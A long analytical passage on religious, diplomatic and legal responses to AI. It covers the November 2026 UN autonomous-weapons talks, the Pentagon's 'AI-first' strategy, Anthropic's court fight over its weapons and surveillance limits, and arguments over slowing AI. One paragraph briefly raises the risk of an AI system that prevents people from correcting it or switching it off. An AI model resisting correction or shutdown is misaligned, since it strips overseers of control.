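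The Gospels offer a stronger argument from healing. In Luke's account, Jesus heals a woman on the Sabbath who has been bent double for eighteen years. The leader of the synagogue objects that people should come to be healed on the other six days. Waiting would delay her healing by one day, but Jesus calls the objection hypocrisy because his critics untie their own animals on the Sabbath to give them water. A Christian who thinks AI could cure a disease this year may see the same hypocrisy in a bishop who recommends waiting.

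The duty to heal includes a duty not to injure. In 1960 Frances Kelsey, an American drug regulator, refused to approve the sedative thalidomide until its manufacturer supplied better evidence of its safety. The drug was already on sale in other countries, where it caused severe birth defects in about 10,000 babies. Luke's story counts against delaying a cure to obey a rule, but it has little bearing on delays for testing, because Jesus already knew that his cure would work.

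Catholics who favour free markets can draw on a long tradition. In the 1980s the American theologian Michael Novak defended capitalism by arguing that people, made in the image of a Creator, honour him by inventing things and founding businesses. John Paul II praised enterprise in his 1991 encyclical *Centesimus annus* and wrote that the Church "has no models to present" for organising an economy. A Catholic economist could conclude that the Church should teach moral principles and leave the pace of technology to people who know more about it.

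An opponent of slowing AI could also argue that no pope or minister knows enough to choose the right speed for thousands of different uses. If each firm decides for itself, those that adopt AI too early lose money and the others learn from them. This works well when a firm bears the losses from its own mistakes, but badly when someone else is harmed, as when a police force buys faulty software and an innocent man goes to prison. It does not work at all for an accident that nobody survives.

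*Centesimus annus* supports both sides, since John Paul II also wanted a strong legal framework to keep markets in the service of human freedom. Leo's request in paragraph 106 is compatible with this tradition because he leaves schools and hospitals to judge each case and does not set a speed for anyone. His claim in paragraph 107 that politics must be able to slow things down is harder for a free-market Catholic to accept, because officials would make the choice.

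### Adoption and the resilience of society

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) expect AI to improve quickly and to change society greatly. But they argue that how soon society changes will depend more on how fast people and organisations change than on progress in capability. They think company leaders who promise a century of progress in a few years overlook these bottlenecks, as do critics who see slower capability growth as the main way to keep society safe.

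Their main example is medicine. AI may soon discover drugs much faster, but clinical trials would still take years. They want researchers to ask whether trials could become faster without becoming less safe. The time needed for trials weakens the argument that slowing AI would lead to deaths, since patients would not receive cures as soon as a model was finished. If trials and manufacturing caused most of the delay in treatment, slowing AI by a few months might lead to few deaths, and better trials might save more people than faster AI.

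Their alternative to relying on slower AI is resilience, which means making society better able to withstand and recover from harm. Suppose AI agents shut down a hospital's computers. People may die if staff need three weeks to restore the patient records, but the attack is only a nuisance if tested backups let them restore everything in an hour. The backups work whichever country built the AI, so resilience does not depend on China agreeing to slow down. Kapoor and his colleagues consider it the most neglected defence.

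The approach cannot help people recover from an AI system that prevents them from correcting it or switching it off. Attackers may also gain much stronger tools before hospitals have finished rebuilding their systems. Kapoor and colleagues accept that slowing change "can buy valuable time", but they object to slowing it simply to preserve existing arrangements, for example by resisting self-driving cars that are safer than human drivers.

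Two of the three were more sceptical in 2025. In *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) expected AI's great social and economic effects to take decades, and warned that drastic measures against superintelligence would make things much worse if AI turned out to resemble earlier technologies. They now take recursive self-improvement seriously enough to test for it. In their first results, expert reviewers firmly rejected research papers that AI agents had written. This is consistent with Amodei's report that AI already speeds up the building of its successors, because an assistant can save researchers much time without being able to replace them.

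Like Kapoor and his colleagues, Leo is chiefly concerned with how schools, hospitals and governments adopt AI, which puts him closer to them than to the heads of the AI companies. He complains that institutions lag behind AI, but he asks them to adopt it more slowly at times, while Kapoor and his colleagues put more weight on reforming institutions so that they can adopt it well.

### Disagreements about facts and about values

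Many of these disputes are about facts. A negotiation could reveal whether China would accept inspectors, and engineers could test whether inspectors can tell a data centre training a model from one serving customers. Medical records will show how quickly discoveries made with AI reach patients. The case for delay depends most on how far a year of safety research reduces the risk of catastrophe, which is much harder to measure.

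Evidence would not settle whether future people count. Two officials could agree that a year's delay would reduce the risk of extinction by 0.2 percentage points, accept all the other numbers in the example, and still disagree about whether to wait. An official who counts only people alive today would launch now, because she needs a reduction of at least 0.7 points to justify the delay. A colleague who counts future generations would wait, because a reduction of 0.1 points would be enough.

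It is also a question of values whether anyone may risk other people's lives without their consent, and how much freedom a society should give up for safety. The argument about power involves both facts and values. Historians can study how often emergency powers outlast an emergency, but someone must still decide whether an overpowerful government would be worse than an overpowerful company. Thiel's claim about who serves the Antichrist is a factual one, but he offers no test that could show it to be false.

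## How the United Nations weapons talks have answered the call for a ban

The Holy See and the interfaith group of 2023 both asked states to ban autonomous weapons that target people. In November 2026 states met in Geneva to decide whether to start negotiating a treaty. After five days they agreed to spend two more years working on an instrument that may never be legally binding.

### How one state can block a decision

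Under the 1980 Weapons Convention, states add a separate protocol for each kind of weapon they want to ban or restrict. The convention has five protocols, including one on blinding lasers (Løvold, 2026, *Cross-regional group of seven moves to launch AI weapons treaty talks*). The newest dates from 2003, and a ban on autonomous weapons would be the sixth.

A protocol binds only the states that accept it, so Russia could let the others write one and then refuse to join. But a treaty can damage the reputation of countries that stay outside it. At a preparatory meeting in September 2026, India's delegate asked states not to stigmatise new technologies, according to the transcript in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*.

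The 128 parties decide by consensus. Any single country can therefore block an agreement, and the others tend to settle for what the least willing will accept (ABC News, *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks*, 2026). Some states that want progress still prefer to keep the talks within the Convention. South Africa asked for treaty negotiations in September but warned against moving them elsewhere, because the Convention brings together countries with very different military power.

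A majority can start negotiations on a new protocol despite the veto. The Stop Killer Robots coalition, which has campaigned since 2013, describes the procedure in *Taking the next step, protecting humanity* (2026). Under Article 8 of the Convention, any state may propose a protocol in writing. The UN Secretary-General then asks all the parties for their views, and if at least 65 agree, a negotiating conference open to every country follows. Negotiators would still have to agree on a text and persuade states to join.

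### Twelve years of talks

Christof Heyns's 2013 report began the UN debate on autonomous weapons, and the parties to the Weapons Convention held their first expert meeting on the subject in 2014. In 2016 they set up a formal Group of Governmental Experts, open to all parties, which agreed on eleven non-binding guiding principles in 2019. Many states hoped that the December 2021 review conference would open treaty negotiations, but the parties agreed only to two more weeks of expert meetings, in March and July 2022 (United Nations, 2022).

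In 2023 the parties gave the experts the more definite task of formulating "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature", according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*. Supporters of a treaty also turned to the General Assembly, where resolutions need only a majority but do not bind states. The Assembly passed resolutions on the weapons in December 2023 and December 2024. Austria and 20 other states drafted a third, the UN General Assembly's *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2025), and more than 150 countries voted for it. The United States, which had supported the first two, joined Russia in voting against it.

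### What the expert group agreed in September 2026

The expert group met for 30 days over three years. On its last day its Dutch chair, Robert in den Bosch, "stopped the clock", a diplomatic fiction that lets a meeting run past its deadline. The group adopted its report by consensus that night. The chair dates the adoption to Friday 4 September, a day later than Vatican News does.

The report defines an autonomous weapon by what it can do, regardless of what its makers built it for. According to a United Nations transcript, the chair put on record how the group understood one difficult case. If soldiers pick a particular enemy formation as the target, they have chosen the group of targets themselves. But if they specify only a category and the system works out which objects to attack, the definition covers the system. The officer who launched a munition against any vehicle matching a stored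 profile would therefore have used an autonomous weapon, but she might not have if she had sent it against a column of tanks she had already identified.

France's delegate described the report as prohibiting some systems and regulating the others. According to the chair's summary, the prohibitions come from humanitarian law, which already forbids weapons that nobody can aim at a military target. That would rule out a munition that could not distinguish a tank from a bus, but probably not one that reliably found and killed enemy soldiers. Stop Killer Robots complained in August that states had not addressed weapons that target people, and Austria said a few delegations then had important paragraphs deleted at the last minute.

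Under the report, states should reduce risks at each stage of the life of any weapon that remains legal. People must be able to understand how the weapon will be used and what effects to expect. States must also review whether new weapons are lawful, and the report includes measures on responsibility and accountability.

The experts settled on the phrase "control and human judgment", with the stated purpose of ensuring that armies obey the law. Italy's delegate explained that people may exercise this control and judgment "directly or indirectly". An officer who sets a weapon's area and time limits could therefore comply without approving each strike. Turkey stated for the record that the phrase creates no new legal standard and does not require constant direct control. Russia wants each state to choose its own forms of control. The phrase would rule out very little if every government could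 interpret it for itself.

Legal compliance alone would not satisfy the Holy See. Stop Killer Robots similarly warned that a narrow focus on the law could make human control seem less important than it is.

Panama regretted that the report left out ethical considerations and practical guidance on applying human judgement. France listed other gaps, including the lack of limits on how far a system may change the parameters of its own mission. For example, the experts did not agree on a rule for a drone that an army sends to search one valley for an hour, but that finds nothing and moves on to the next valley, where there is a village.

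The American delegation, by contrast, praised the report's "tremendous accomplishments". Someone familiar with the talks told the Washington Post that it had been "death by a thousand paper cuts". Løvold says the United States and Russia weakened the text. Both descriptions can be accurate, since the United States wanted a text that clarified existing law and largely got one.

### How many states want a treaty

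Campaigners and journalists quote several figures for treaty support, each measuring something different. Stop Killer Robots counts 130 countries that favour a binding instrument in principle. The Convention has only 128 parties, and several of them oppose a treaty, so some of the 130 must be outside the Convention. About 100 countries backed binding rules within a short time at the November conference, according to a Reuters report in Chronicle.lu, *States Agree to UN Talks Aiming to Regulate 'Killer Robots' by 2028* (2026).

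| Number of states | What they supported | Date |
|---|---|---|
| 130 | A legally binding instrument, in principle | Counted by August 2026 |
| About 100 | Negotiating binding rules soon | November 2026 |
| Over 70, of which 66 are parties to the Convention | Starting negotiations from the experts' draft | Counted by August 2026 |
| 163 | Negotiations on "an instrument", not necessarily binding | 29 October 2026 |

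The last figure is from a vote in the General Assembly's First Committee, which deals with disarmament. *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes* (Løvold, 2026) reports that five countries voted against the resolution and nine abstained. The five were the United States, Russia, Israel, Belarus and North Korea. The resolution attracted more support than a treaty does partly because it required less, so a government that wanted only voluntary guidelines could vote for it.

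The figure of 70 is lower because it includes only states that accepted a particular draft as a starting point. They accepted it before changes in the final week weakened it, and some may like the weaker version less.

Article 8 requires 65 parties, a majority, to call a separate negotiating conference. The 66 that were ready to negotiate from the draft would have been just enough if all of them had also agreed to use that procedure, and the 100 or so that backed binding rules in November would have been more than enough. Russia and the United States can block a decision at a review conference, but they cannot by themselves stop a majority from calling a separate one. Supporters have not called one so far, and some, such as South Africa, fear that rival forums would divide states further.

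Public support also appears to be strong. Løvold cites a survey by the polling firm Dynata and the Future of Life Institute in which 94 per cent of British respondents favoured a treaty to control AI weapons. The Institute campaigns for such a treaty, so the survey's wording may have raised that figure, but earlier Ipsos polling also found broad opposition to fully autonomous weapons across 28 countries. Lawyers who invoke the Martens clause can cite such surveys alongside religious declarations.

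### Five days in November

In 2023, UN Secretary-General António Guterres and the president of the Red Cross, Mirjana Spoljaric, jointly asked states to agree on prohibitions and restrictions on autonomous weapons. Silverman (2026) reports in *Pope Leo says AI ‘must be disarmed’ ahead of weapons talks* that the two renewed their appeal in August 2026, warning that the world was "dangerously close to crossing a moral red line" by letting machines target people.

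In October, Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed 25 days of negotiations in 2027, with a draft protocol by the end of that year. Elmer Schialer, the Peruvian ambassador who was to chair the relevant committee, proposed a slower timetable of 15 days in each of 2027 and 2028. Campaigners wanted the faster one. Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026), issued jointly with Amnesty International and Stop Killer Robots, argued that the experts had already identified what a treaty needed.

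The opponents had different reasons. Russia's delegate said in September that he saw no convincing argument for new restrictions, because humanitarian law already applies and the weapons could reduce harm. The American delegation wanted a multi-year mandate, technical subgroups, and voluntary exchanges about how each country applies the law. India also asked for more time. Turkey opposed treating the experts' work as a step towards a binding treaty.

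The conference opened on Monday 16 November with a dispute about procedure. Diplomats had expected Russia to object to the custom of letting observers such as the European Union speak (Løvold, 2026, *Russian bid to sideline the EU threatens to derail AI weapons treaty*). Russia blocked the agenda, and the organisers had to cancel some formal meetings. Much of the bargaining took place in private.

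The fullest account of it is in Løvold's *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (2026). He works for Lex International, a legal group that wants a treaty, so his judgements are partisan, but news agencies confirm the main events. He describes how the central sentence changed:

1. Early in the week, a clear majority backed a plan to negotiate a binding protocol by 2028.
2. By Thursday evening, the draft offered "consider and formulate" as an alternative to "negotiate", and "instrument or instruments" as an alternative to "protocol".
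3. At about two o'clock on Saturday morning, the text was to "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions".
4. By half past three, after Russia had objected again, it was to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument".

Supporters gave up the word "protocol" before they gave up "negotiate", and losing "protocol" probably mattered more. A protocol is a treaty, but an instrument can be either a treaty or a set of voluntary guidelines, so states could negotiate an instrument for two years and produce only guidelines.

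Delegates told one another in the corridors that Russia's chief negotiator had no instructions from Moscow to accept negotiations of any kind. If so, better drafting would not have persuaded him that night.

### "Elaborate" or "develop"

Most reports give the agreed verb as "elaborate". The conference's Swiss president, Julien Thöni, told reporters that the parties had agreed to "launch the elaboration of an international instrument", according to The New Indian Express' *Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact* (2026). He confirmed that some countries had rejected "negotiate". A few reports, including Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*, use "develop" instead. Yeni Şafak relied on the French-language Swiss broadcaster RTS, so "develop" is probably a translation of *élaborer*.

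The verb "elaborate" does not rule out a treaty. In 2019 the General Assembly adopted a Russian-backed resolution that set up a committee to "elaborate" a convention on cybercrime, and the result was a binding treaty. But that resolution named a convention as the goal, while the Geneva decision leaves the goal open and requires consensus to settle it.

*UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (News, 2026) reports that over the next two years the expert group will work on the instrument and recommend its legal status, including whether it should become a binding protocol. Thöni expects the process to clarify which weapons humanitarian law forbids and which states can regulate. Even if the experts produce a strong draft, Russia or the United States could refuse in 2028 to make it binding.

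### What officials and campaigners made of the result

Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the agreement a "significant achievement" but acknowledged that people could see the glass as half full or half empty. Guterres had wanted states to conclude a binding treaty by the end of 2026. Nakamitsu stressed that the possibility of a treaty was "still open" and urged governments to start work the following Monday.

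The International Committee of the Red Cross said states had missed an opportunity by not agreeing on "a clear and immediate negotiation mandate", and told them to find a way to honour the vote of the 163 countries. It still wants a treaty that would ban unpredictable autonomous weapons and those that target people, and restrict the rest.

Stop Killer Robots criticised a "watered-down mandate" with no clear path to binding law. Its director, Nicole van Rooijen, warned that delay puts civilians at risk because armies are already using the technology. Verity Coyle of Human Rights Watch called the outcome "disappointing" and said it lacked the urgency the subject needed.

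The Future of Life Institute's founder, Max Tegmark, was harsher, calling the result an "empty agreement" and complaining that states were content to talk for a fourteenth year. Mother Jones' *We Like War Too Much to Agree on Autonomous Weapon Regulations* (2026) reports that his colleague Anna Hehir expects the weapons to spread because criminal groups and even individuals can easily buy or build some of them. A treaty among governments would not stop a gang from building its own drone, though it could restrict the trade in parts and finished weapons.

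Nakamitsu is right that the decision allows a treaty, and it commits states to work on an instrument, which the expert group's earlier mandate did not. But if nothing else changes, the campaigners' prediction is more likely to come true, because the two countries that resisted binding rules in 2026 will have the same veto in 2028, and two more years of use may make their armed forces less willing to give the weapons up. One diplomat from a country that wants new law told Reuters the result was "disappointing but could have been much worse".

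Løvold concludes that states serious about a treaty must now pursue it elsewhere. Governments did this after the Weapons Convention failed to ban anti-personnel mines and cluster munitions, negotiating separate treaties on mines in 1997 and cluster munitions in 2008. Neither the United States nor Russia joined either treaty. Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states have since left the mine treaty because they decided they needed mines against Russia. A treaty on autonomous weapons without the main military powers could stigmatise the weapons and restrain its members, but some members might leave if they felt threatened.

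### The Holy See's requests and the result

The Holy See is a party to the Convention, so it, like Russia, could have blocked the decision. It let the decision pass, although the result falls short of almost everything the Holy See had asked for.

| What the Holy See asked for | What states had agreed by 21 November 2026 |
|---|---|
| An immediate moratorium on developing and using lethal autonomous weapons | No moratorium |
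| A ban on systems that target people or can be expected to cause accidental casualties | No ban, and no mention of "prohibitions and restrictions" in the mandate |
| A binding treaty to regulate the rest | An instrument whose legal force is undecided |
| Control that gives people time to question and refuse a strike | "Control and human judgment" in the experts' report, exercised directly or indirectly |
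| Rules that go beyond existing humanitarian law | Left open, though several states reject them |
| Clear human responsibility, with records to prove it | General measures on accountability, with the practical details unfinished |

The Holy See came closest to getting what it wanted on human control and responsibility. Most governments now accept that people must exercise some judgement over these weapons, and even Russia calls human control an important element. But as Turkey reads the experts' wording, a commander could comply by authorising a mission in advance, with no chance to question a particular strike.

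The lack of a moratorium may matter more than the lack of a treaty. Negotiating a treaty takes years even when every country wants one, and without a moratorium, countries can develop and use the weapons throughout the talks. If an army buys 10,000 autonomous drones in 2027, its government will have a much stronger reason in 2028 to oppose a rule that would make them useless.

### Whether religious appeals moved any government

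Catholicism is the largest religion in six of the seven countries that proposed negotiations, all but New Zealand. The Church may have influenced them, but a long habit of supporting disarmament would explain the position of Austria, Brazil, Ireland and Mexico equally well, since they also led the effort for the 2017 treaty banning nuclear weapons. Italy, whose capital surrounds the Vatican, spoke in September only of progress towards "effective multilateral governance". Countries with few Catholics, such as Norway and Egypt, also support binding rules.

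The reasons governments gave suggest other influences. When Austria and Panama asked for negotiations in September, both cited the joint appeal by Guterres and the Red Cross, and neither mentioned the pope. These are only two statements, and diplomats may prefer to cite the UN at a UN meeting even if a bishop has persuaded their minister.

Pope Leo made his most direct appeal to the conference on 30 October, after the seven countries had made their proposal and a day after the General Assembly vote, so it cannot have caused either. The Holy See's position paper is dated 19 November, when the word "negotiate" was already in doubt. The Holy See's earlier appeals, which began in 2013, had much more time to influence the talks, but their effect is hard to separate from that of the Red Cross and the campaigners, who were asking for much the same thing.

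The United States is a better test, because religious leaders pressed it directly in 2026. Rabbis, Catholics and others wrote to Congress in April, and in May Vice President Vance publicly agreed with Pope Leo that humans must make life-and-death decisions. But the American government voted against treaty negotiations in October and resisted binding rules in November.

Religious arguments also had little visible effect on the experts' report, which left out the ethical considerations that Panama had wanted.

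## How governments, armed forces and companies have responded

The Pentagon ordered its forces to adopt AI faster ten months before American diplomats resisted binding rules in Geneva. Anthropic, one of the Pentagon's suppliers, refused to drop its limits on autonomous weapons, and Catholic scholars supported the company in court. President Trump has similarly resisted religious leaders who want more caution about AI in general, though not every government has.

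### The Pentagon's strategy of January 2026

Pete Hegseth heads what the Trump administration calls the Department of War. In its AI strategy of 9 January 2026 (Department of War, 2026), he ordered American forces to become "AI-first". He started seven projects, each with a single leader and monthly progress reports. One develops AI agents to help manage battles, "from campaign planning to kill chain execution". Another pairs elite units with technology companies to find new ways of fighting. A third aims to turn intelligence into weapons "in hours not years".

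Hegseth created a board that meets monthly and can waive any requirement that is not in a statute. That power seems to cover Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's policy on human judgment, because the directive is not a statute. Hegseth does not mention the directive, though, or order anyone to build weapons that choose their own targets.

The strategy's main principle is that "speed wins". Hegseth writes that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment", meaning he would rather use AI that sometimes departs from people's intentions than wait for something better. Pope Leo holds that speed must never be the supreme motive for an irreversible decision. The two statements are strictly compatible, because Hegseth is writing about how fast an army acquires software and Leo about how fast it decides to kill. An army could buy software quickly and still give its officers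 time to consider each strike.

However, Hegseth also wants forces to receive the latest AI models within 30 days of their public release. If a laboratory released a new model every two months, officers would have about two months to learn each one's faults. The Holy See requires the people who authorise a weapon to take account of its limits, which would be hard on that schedule. Staff at Central Command had used Maven for years, yet they reportedly misjudged what it would check for them before the strike on the school in Minab.

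The Holy See's diplomats were asking for the opposite policy. In February, Monsignor Pacho called for an immediate moratorium on autonomous weapons and complained that a diplomacy "based on force" was replacing one that seeks consensus. Crux (2026) discussed his speech alongside Hegseth's memo and noted that companies reluctant to help the Pentagon with autonomous weapons already faced threats.

### Anthropic's two limits

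Those threats came from another part of the strategy, which required that, within 180 days, every Pentagon contract for AI allow "any lawful use". Anthropic's contracts did not allow this, because its terms for the Pentagon had always prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. American defence and intelligence agencies had used its model, Claude, since 2024, and a special government version since March 2025.

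The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), the fullest account of these events, records that in autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to remove every restriction. The company gave up most but kept those two. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, explained in emails to Emil Michael, the Pentagon's head of research, that Claude could not yet carry out autonomous warfare reliably and that a mistake could have grave consequences.

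Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February 2026 and praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities". He called Anthropic's concerns "understandable" but said that other suppliers had never raised them. He gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept all lawful uses. If it refused, he would declare it a "supply chain risk", a label the government normally reserves for firms tied to foreign adversaries, according to Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). Alternatively, he might use an emergency law to force the company to supply Claude without restrictions, which would treat Anthropic as essential rather than as a danger to national security.

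Amodei replied publicly on 26 February that the company could not agree "in good conscience". The next afternoon Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth's formal determination followed on 3 March, and his department ordered Anthropic's products removed from its systems within 180 days, according to the National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* (2026). Freedom Bunker, citing CNBC, reports that the military still used the company's models to support operations in the Iran war after the talks collapsed.

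The Pentagon has said it does not intend to use Claude for either purpose, according to NTD's *Federal Appeals Court Allows Pentagon to Designate Anthropic as a Supply-Chain Risk*. If so, the dispute was less about a particular weapon than about who may set the limits. Michael later said that "no private company will insert their opinions in the chain of command", quoted in MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation*.

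He has a reasonable point. Voters can remove a president but not Anthropic's chief executive, and Leo himself objects when a few companies decide for everyone. But the Pentagon could have met that objection by buying from another company, and Amodei repeatedly offered to help it switch. The punishment went much further. Trump's order also covered civilian agencies, and Hegseth tried to stop defence contractors from doing any business with Anthropic.

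### Two courts and two laws

Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March because Hegseth had relied on two laws. In California, Judge Rita Lin temporarily blocked the government's measures that month. In Washington, the federal appeals court refused on 8 April to suspend the other designation while it considered the case. The court weighed a financial risk to one company against the military's need for AI during a war, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. The two courts also reached opposite final rulings.

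| | California, 27 August | Washington, 25 September |
|---|---|---|
| Who can be a supply chain risk | An "adversary" who might sabotage or subvert a system | "Any person" who might sabotage or "otherwise manipulate" a product |
| Why the Pentagon acted, in the court's view | To make a public example of a critic | Because Anthropic refused a contract term the Pentagon thought essential |
| Result | Anthropic won | The Pentagon won by two votes to one |

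Lin found that the government had violated Anthropic's rights to free speech and due process. By then, the government had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose workings people cannot inspect. Lin added that the Pentagon was free to choose its suppliers, so the military would not have to accept Anthropic's limits even if the company won on every point.

In Washington, Judge Gregory Katsas reasoned that Anthropic, whatever its motives, had "manipulated" Claude by training it to refuse certain tasks, so the Pentagon could reasonably fear that a defence system built on Claude might "fail to engage". Lin had described the limits on military use as purely contractual, because Anthropic could not enforce them technically or see how the Pentagon used the model. The government no longer claimed that the company could alter the model after delivery. But the Washington court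 thought it was enough that Anthropic trained Claude and could in theory send updates, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026).

Judge Karen Henderson dissented. She thought Congress meant the law for threats such as sabotage by foreign adversaries, not for an American company that openly builds safety restrictions into its products. Her objection matters to religious believers in the arms trade. If a Catholic engineer's firm sold targeting software that required a person to approve each strike, and refused to remove that restriction, the Pentagon might be able to exclude the firm from defence work as a security risk under the majority's reading.

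Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* that Anthropic made the request on 13 October. According to Foretek (2026), in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*, the government opposed it on 18 November, arguing that the case raised no broadly significant legal question. Two days later, Michael said on television that Anthropic was "definitely" still a risk. He complained that the company also barred weapons development and battlefield management, though Lin says it had kept only the two limits.

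### What the Catholic scholars argued

Fourteen Catholic Moral Theologians and Ethicists (2026) filed a brief in Washington on 16 March in support of Anthropic. They included Charles Camosy of the Catholic University of America and Brian Patrick Green, a technology ethicist who later supported calls to slow AI development. They wrote as individuals, not on behalf of the Church. The brief includes a four-step argument about weapons.

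1. An act of war is just only if its force is proportionate to a legitimate military goal and it respects the immunity of non-combatants.
2. Both judgments require prudence, which is more than matching patterns.
3. A human being must therefore make them about the particular use of force.
4. Weapons that select and attack targets "without meaningful human oversight" leave that judgment out, so no use of them can be just.

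The scholars' brief shows how much a prohibition on machine killing can draw from just war theory, at least if one accepts the third step, although Leo called the theory outdated two months later. They think the weapons fail the test "by definition". That claim is too strong in the case of the officer who sends her munition over the desert for ten minutes to find tanks, since she has made a judgment about that particular attack. But the scholars might reply that she exercised meaningful oversight and that they were not writing about her.

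On surveillance, they appealed to privacy and to subsidiarity, the Catholic principle that the smallest, most local body able to handle a matter should do so. Mass surveillance violates this principle by giving a distant authority the power to watch and judge people it does not know.

The scholars openly disagreed with Anthropic about weapons. Amodei objects that today's AI is not reliable enough, but they would refuse autonomous weapons "even if shown to be perfectly reliable". Camosy summarized their underlying view as "War is a human activity" (quoted in Crux's *Prominent Catholic thinkers pen brief for embattled AI giant Anthropic* (2026)). They agreed with Amodei that AI is not yet reliable enough, and contrasted the Pentagon's attitude with that of Waymo, which expects its driverless cars to be at least ten times safer than human drivers. If a future Claude met a similar standard in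 war, Anthropic's reason for refusing would no longer apply.

Foretek (2026), in *Catholic Scholars, Ex-Nat'l Security Officials Back Anthropic*, reports that Catholic theologians returned to court on 20 October to support a rehearing, on the same day as the former CIA director Leon Panetta. A technology group concerned with faith and family had filed its own brief in April, and the Interfaith Center on Corporate Responsibility had joined a brief by investors. Former service secretaries and retired senior officers also backed Anthropic, so its supporters were not only critics of the military.

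The government also had outside support. Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank aligned with Trump, criticised Lin's ruling in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (Thayer, 2026). He argued that the ruling gave too little weight to the uncertainty commanders face when a supplier keeps control over lawful uses of a vital system. Commanders do need to know what their equipment will do, but if a limit is clearly written, they can know about it in advance and plan around it or use another product.

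The judges could decide the case without asking whether a machine should be allowed to kill, because it depended on the wording of two statutes and on Anthropic's constitutional rights. A win for Anthropic would protect a company that refuses to take part in autonomous warfare but would not stop the Pentagon from buying the same capability from a company that agrees. The American bishops had asked for something broader in their June 2025 priorities on AI, calling it essential that human beings keep control over "any weapon system". Only Congress or the Pentagon could impose that requirement on every supplier.

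### Limits in the French and British forces

In 2021 the French defence ministry's ethics committee rejected fully autonomous lethal weapons, which could change their own mission with no human involved. It accepted weapons with some autonomous functions as long as commanders set their task and limits. In 2022 the British defence ministry similarly ruled out weapons that identify, select and attack targets without "context-appropriate human involvement".

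The French and British policies would probably let an officer send a munition to search a small area for tanks. They are stricter than a promise to obey the law, but they fall well short of the Holy See's demand for a ban on weapons that target people. Either country can also change its policy without asking any other, which is one reason the Holy See wants a treaty.

### Trump's "hoax" and his speech to the United Nations

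On 14 September 2026, two days after Amodei published his essay asking companies to slow down, Trump called the alarm over AI a "hoax". He was speaking by phone to Jensen Huang, head of the chip maker Nvidia, who was on stage at a conference in Los Angeles, according to Angelus News.

He told the UN General Assembly on 22 September that the United States "totally rejects" any "globalist scheme" to control AI. He said his government would now call the technology "super intelligence" because "artificial" made it sound fake. He compared people who warn about AI with those who had warned about climate change and, according to Mint's *‘Russia hoax’! Trump rejects ‘globalist scheme’ to control AI at UNGA speech*, linked them to the people behind what he calls the Russia hoax. He attacked the critics' reliability without addressing their evidence, and he overlooked that some of the most prominent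 warnings now come from executives whose companies profit from AI.

In the longer extracts in RedState's *Trump* (2026), Trump acknowledged some danger, saying "we have to be careful". He said the Department of Justice would watch the technology closely and that law enforcement could "rein things in if we have to". But his policy was to "encourage it, not rein it in", because he believed that whoever wins the AI race "wins".

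His approach would let companies build what they like and have prosecutors act after something goes wrong. This can work for fraud, because a court can make the company repay its victims, but it works badly for the harms that most worry Leo and Amodei, because nobody could undo them.

Other governments disagreed with Trump that week. Leaders of more than 20 countries had just called for binding safety measures on advanced AI, though neither the United States nor China joined them, according to Gulf News' *Trump at UN opposes global AI rules, calls them ‘globalist scheme’*. Guterres asked the two powers to start talking, as the United States and the Soviet Union had done during the Cold War. Even Trump's government was discussing a channel with China for raising concerns about AI. Cardinal Pietro Parolin, the Vatican's secretary of state, told the UN in September that control of such tools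 must not stay with "a select few", according to IBTimes UK's *Pope Leo's Warning About AI Weapons Reveals a Wider Divide* (2026).

### The American bishops and Congress

On 16 September the American bishops' administrative committee met technology firms and AI specialists in Washington and then unanimously approved a task force on human dignity in the age of AI. Later that day, the bishops took their case to Congress. The task force's chairman, Bishop Oscar Cantú of San Jose, whose diocese includes much of Silicon Valley, told reporters that Pope Leo had given the Church "marching orders".

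Four days after Amodei asked for AI development to slow down, the bishops asked for guardrails and child protection but not for a slowdown. Their position follows the encyclical quite closely, since Leo's own request for a slower pace is about adopting AI. Legislators can also support the bishops' requests without taking a side on superintelligence.

By 4 December, members of Congress had made three major proposals to regulate frontier AI, according to *The strongest AI bills yet*, an article in the newsletter Transformer. None had yet become law. All three would let the government block dangerous models, and one would also let it limit how fast capabilities grow.

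### Burnham's appeal for human control

The British prime minister, Andy Burnham, came closer to the religious position in a speech on 30 November. According to the Prime Minister's Office, he asked nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI, and warned that AI might soon improve itself without human direction. Britain will lead the G20 group of large economies in 2027 and wants the group to adopt a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, independent checks and the disclosure of risks and incidents.

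The compact could begin to build the international institutions that Leo finds lacking, but Burnham did not propose a limit on the pace of AI development. A government could sign a promise of human control and still let its laboratories work as fast as they liked. Independent checks would slow a laboratory only if somebody could stop it when it failed one. The United States also belongs to the G20, and its president had rejected international control of AI ten weeks earlier.

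### What the public thinks

Polls suggest that both the religious objection to machine killing and the wish for slower AI have wide support. In late 2020 the polling firm Ipsos asked roughly 500 or 1,000 adults in each of 28 countries about autonomous weapons. Sixty-one per cent opposed using them in war and 21 per cent supported it. Among the opponents, 66 per cent said machines should not be allowed to kill, and 53 per cent said nobody would be accountable. These are two of Leo's main arguments, and the poll took place more than five years before his encyclical.

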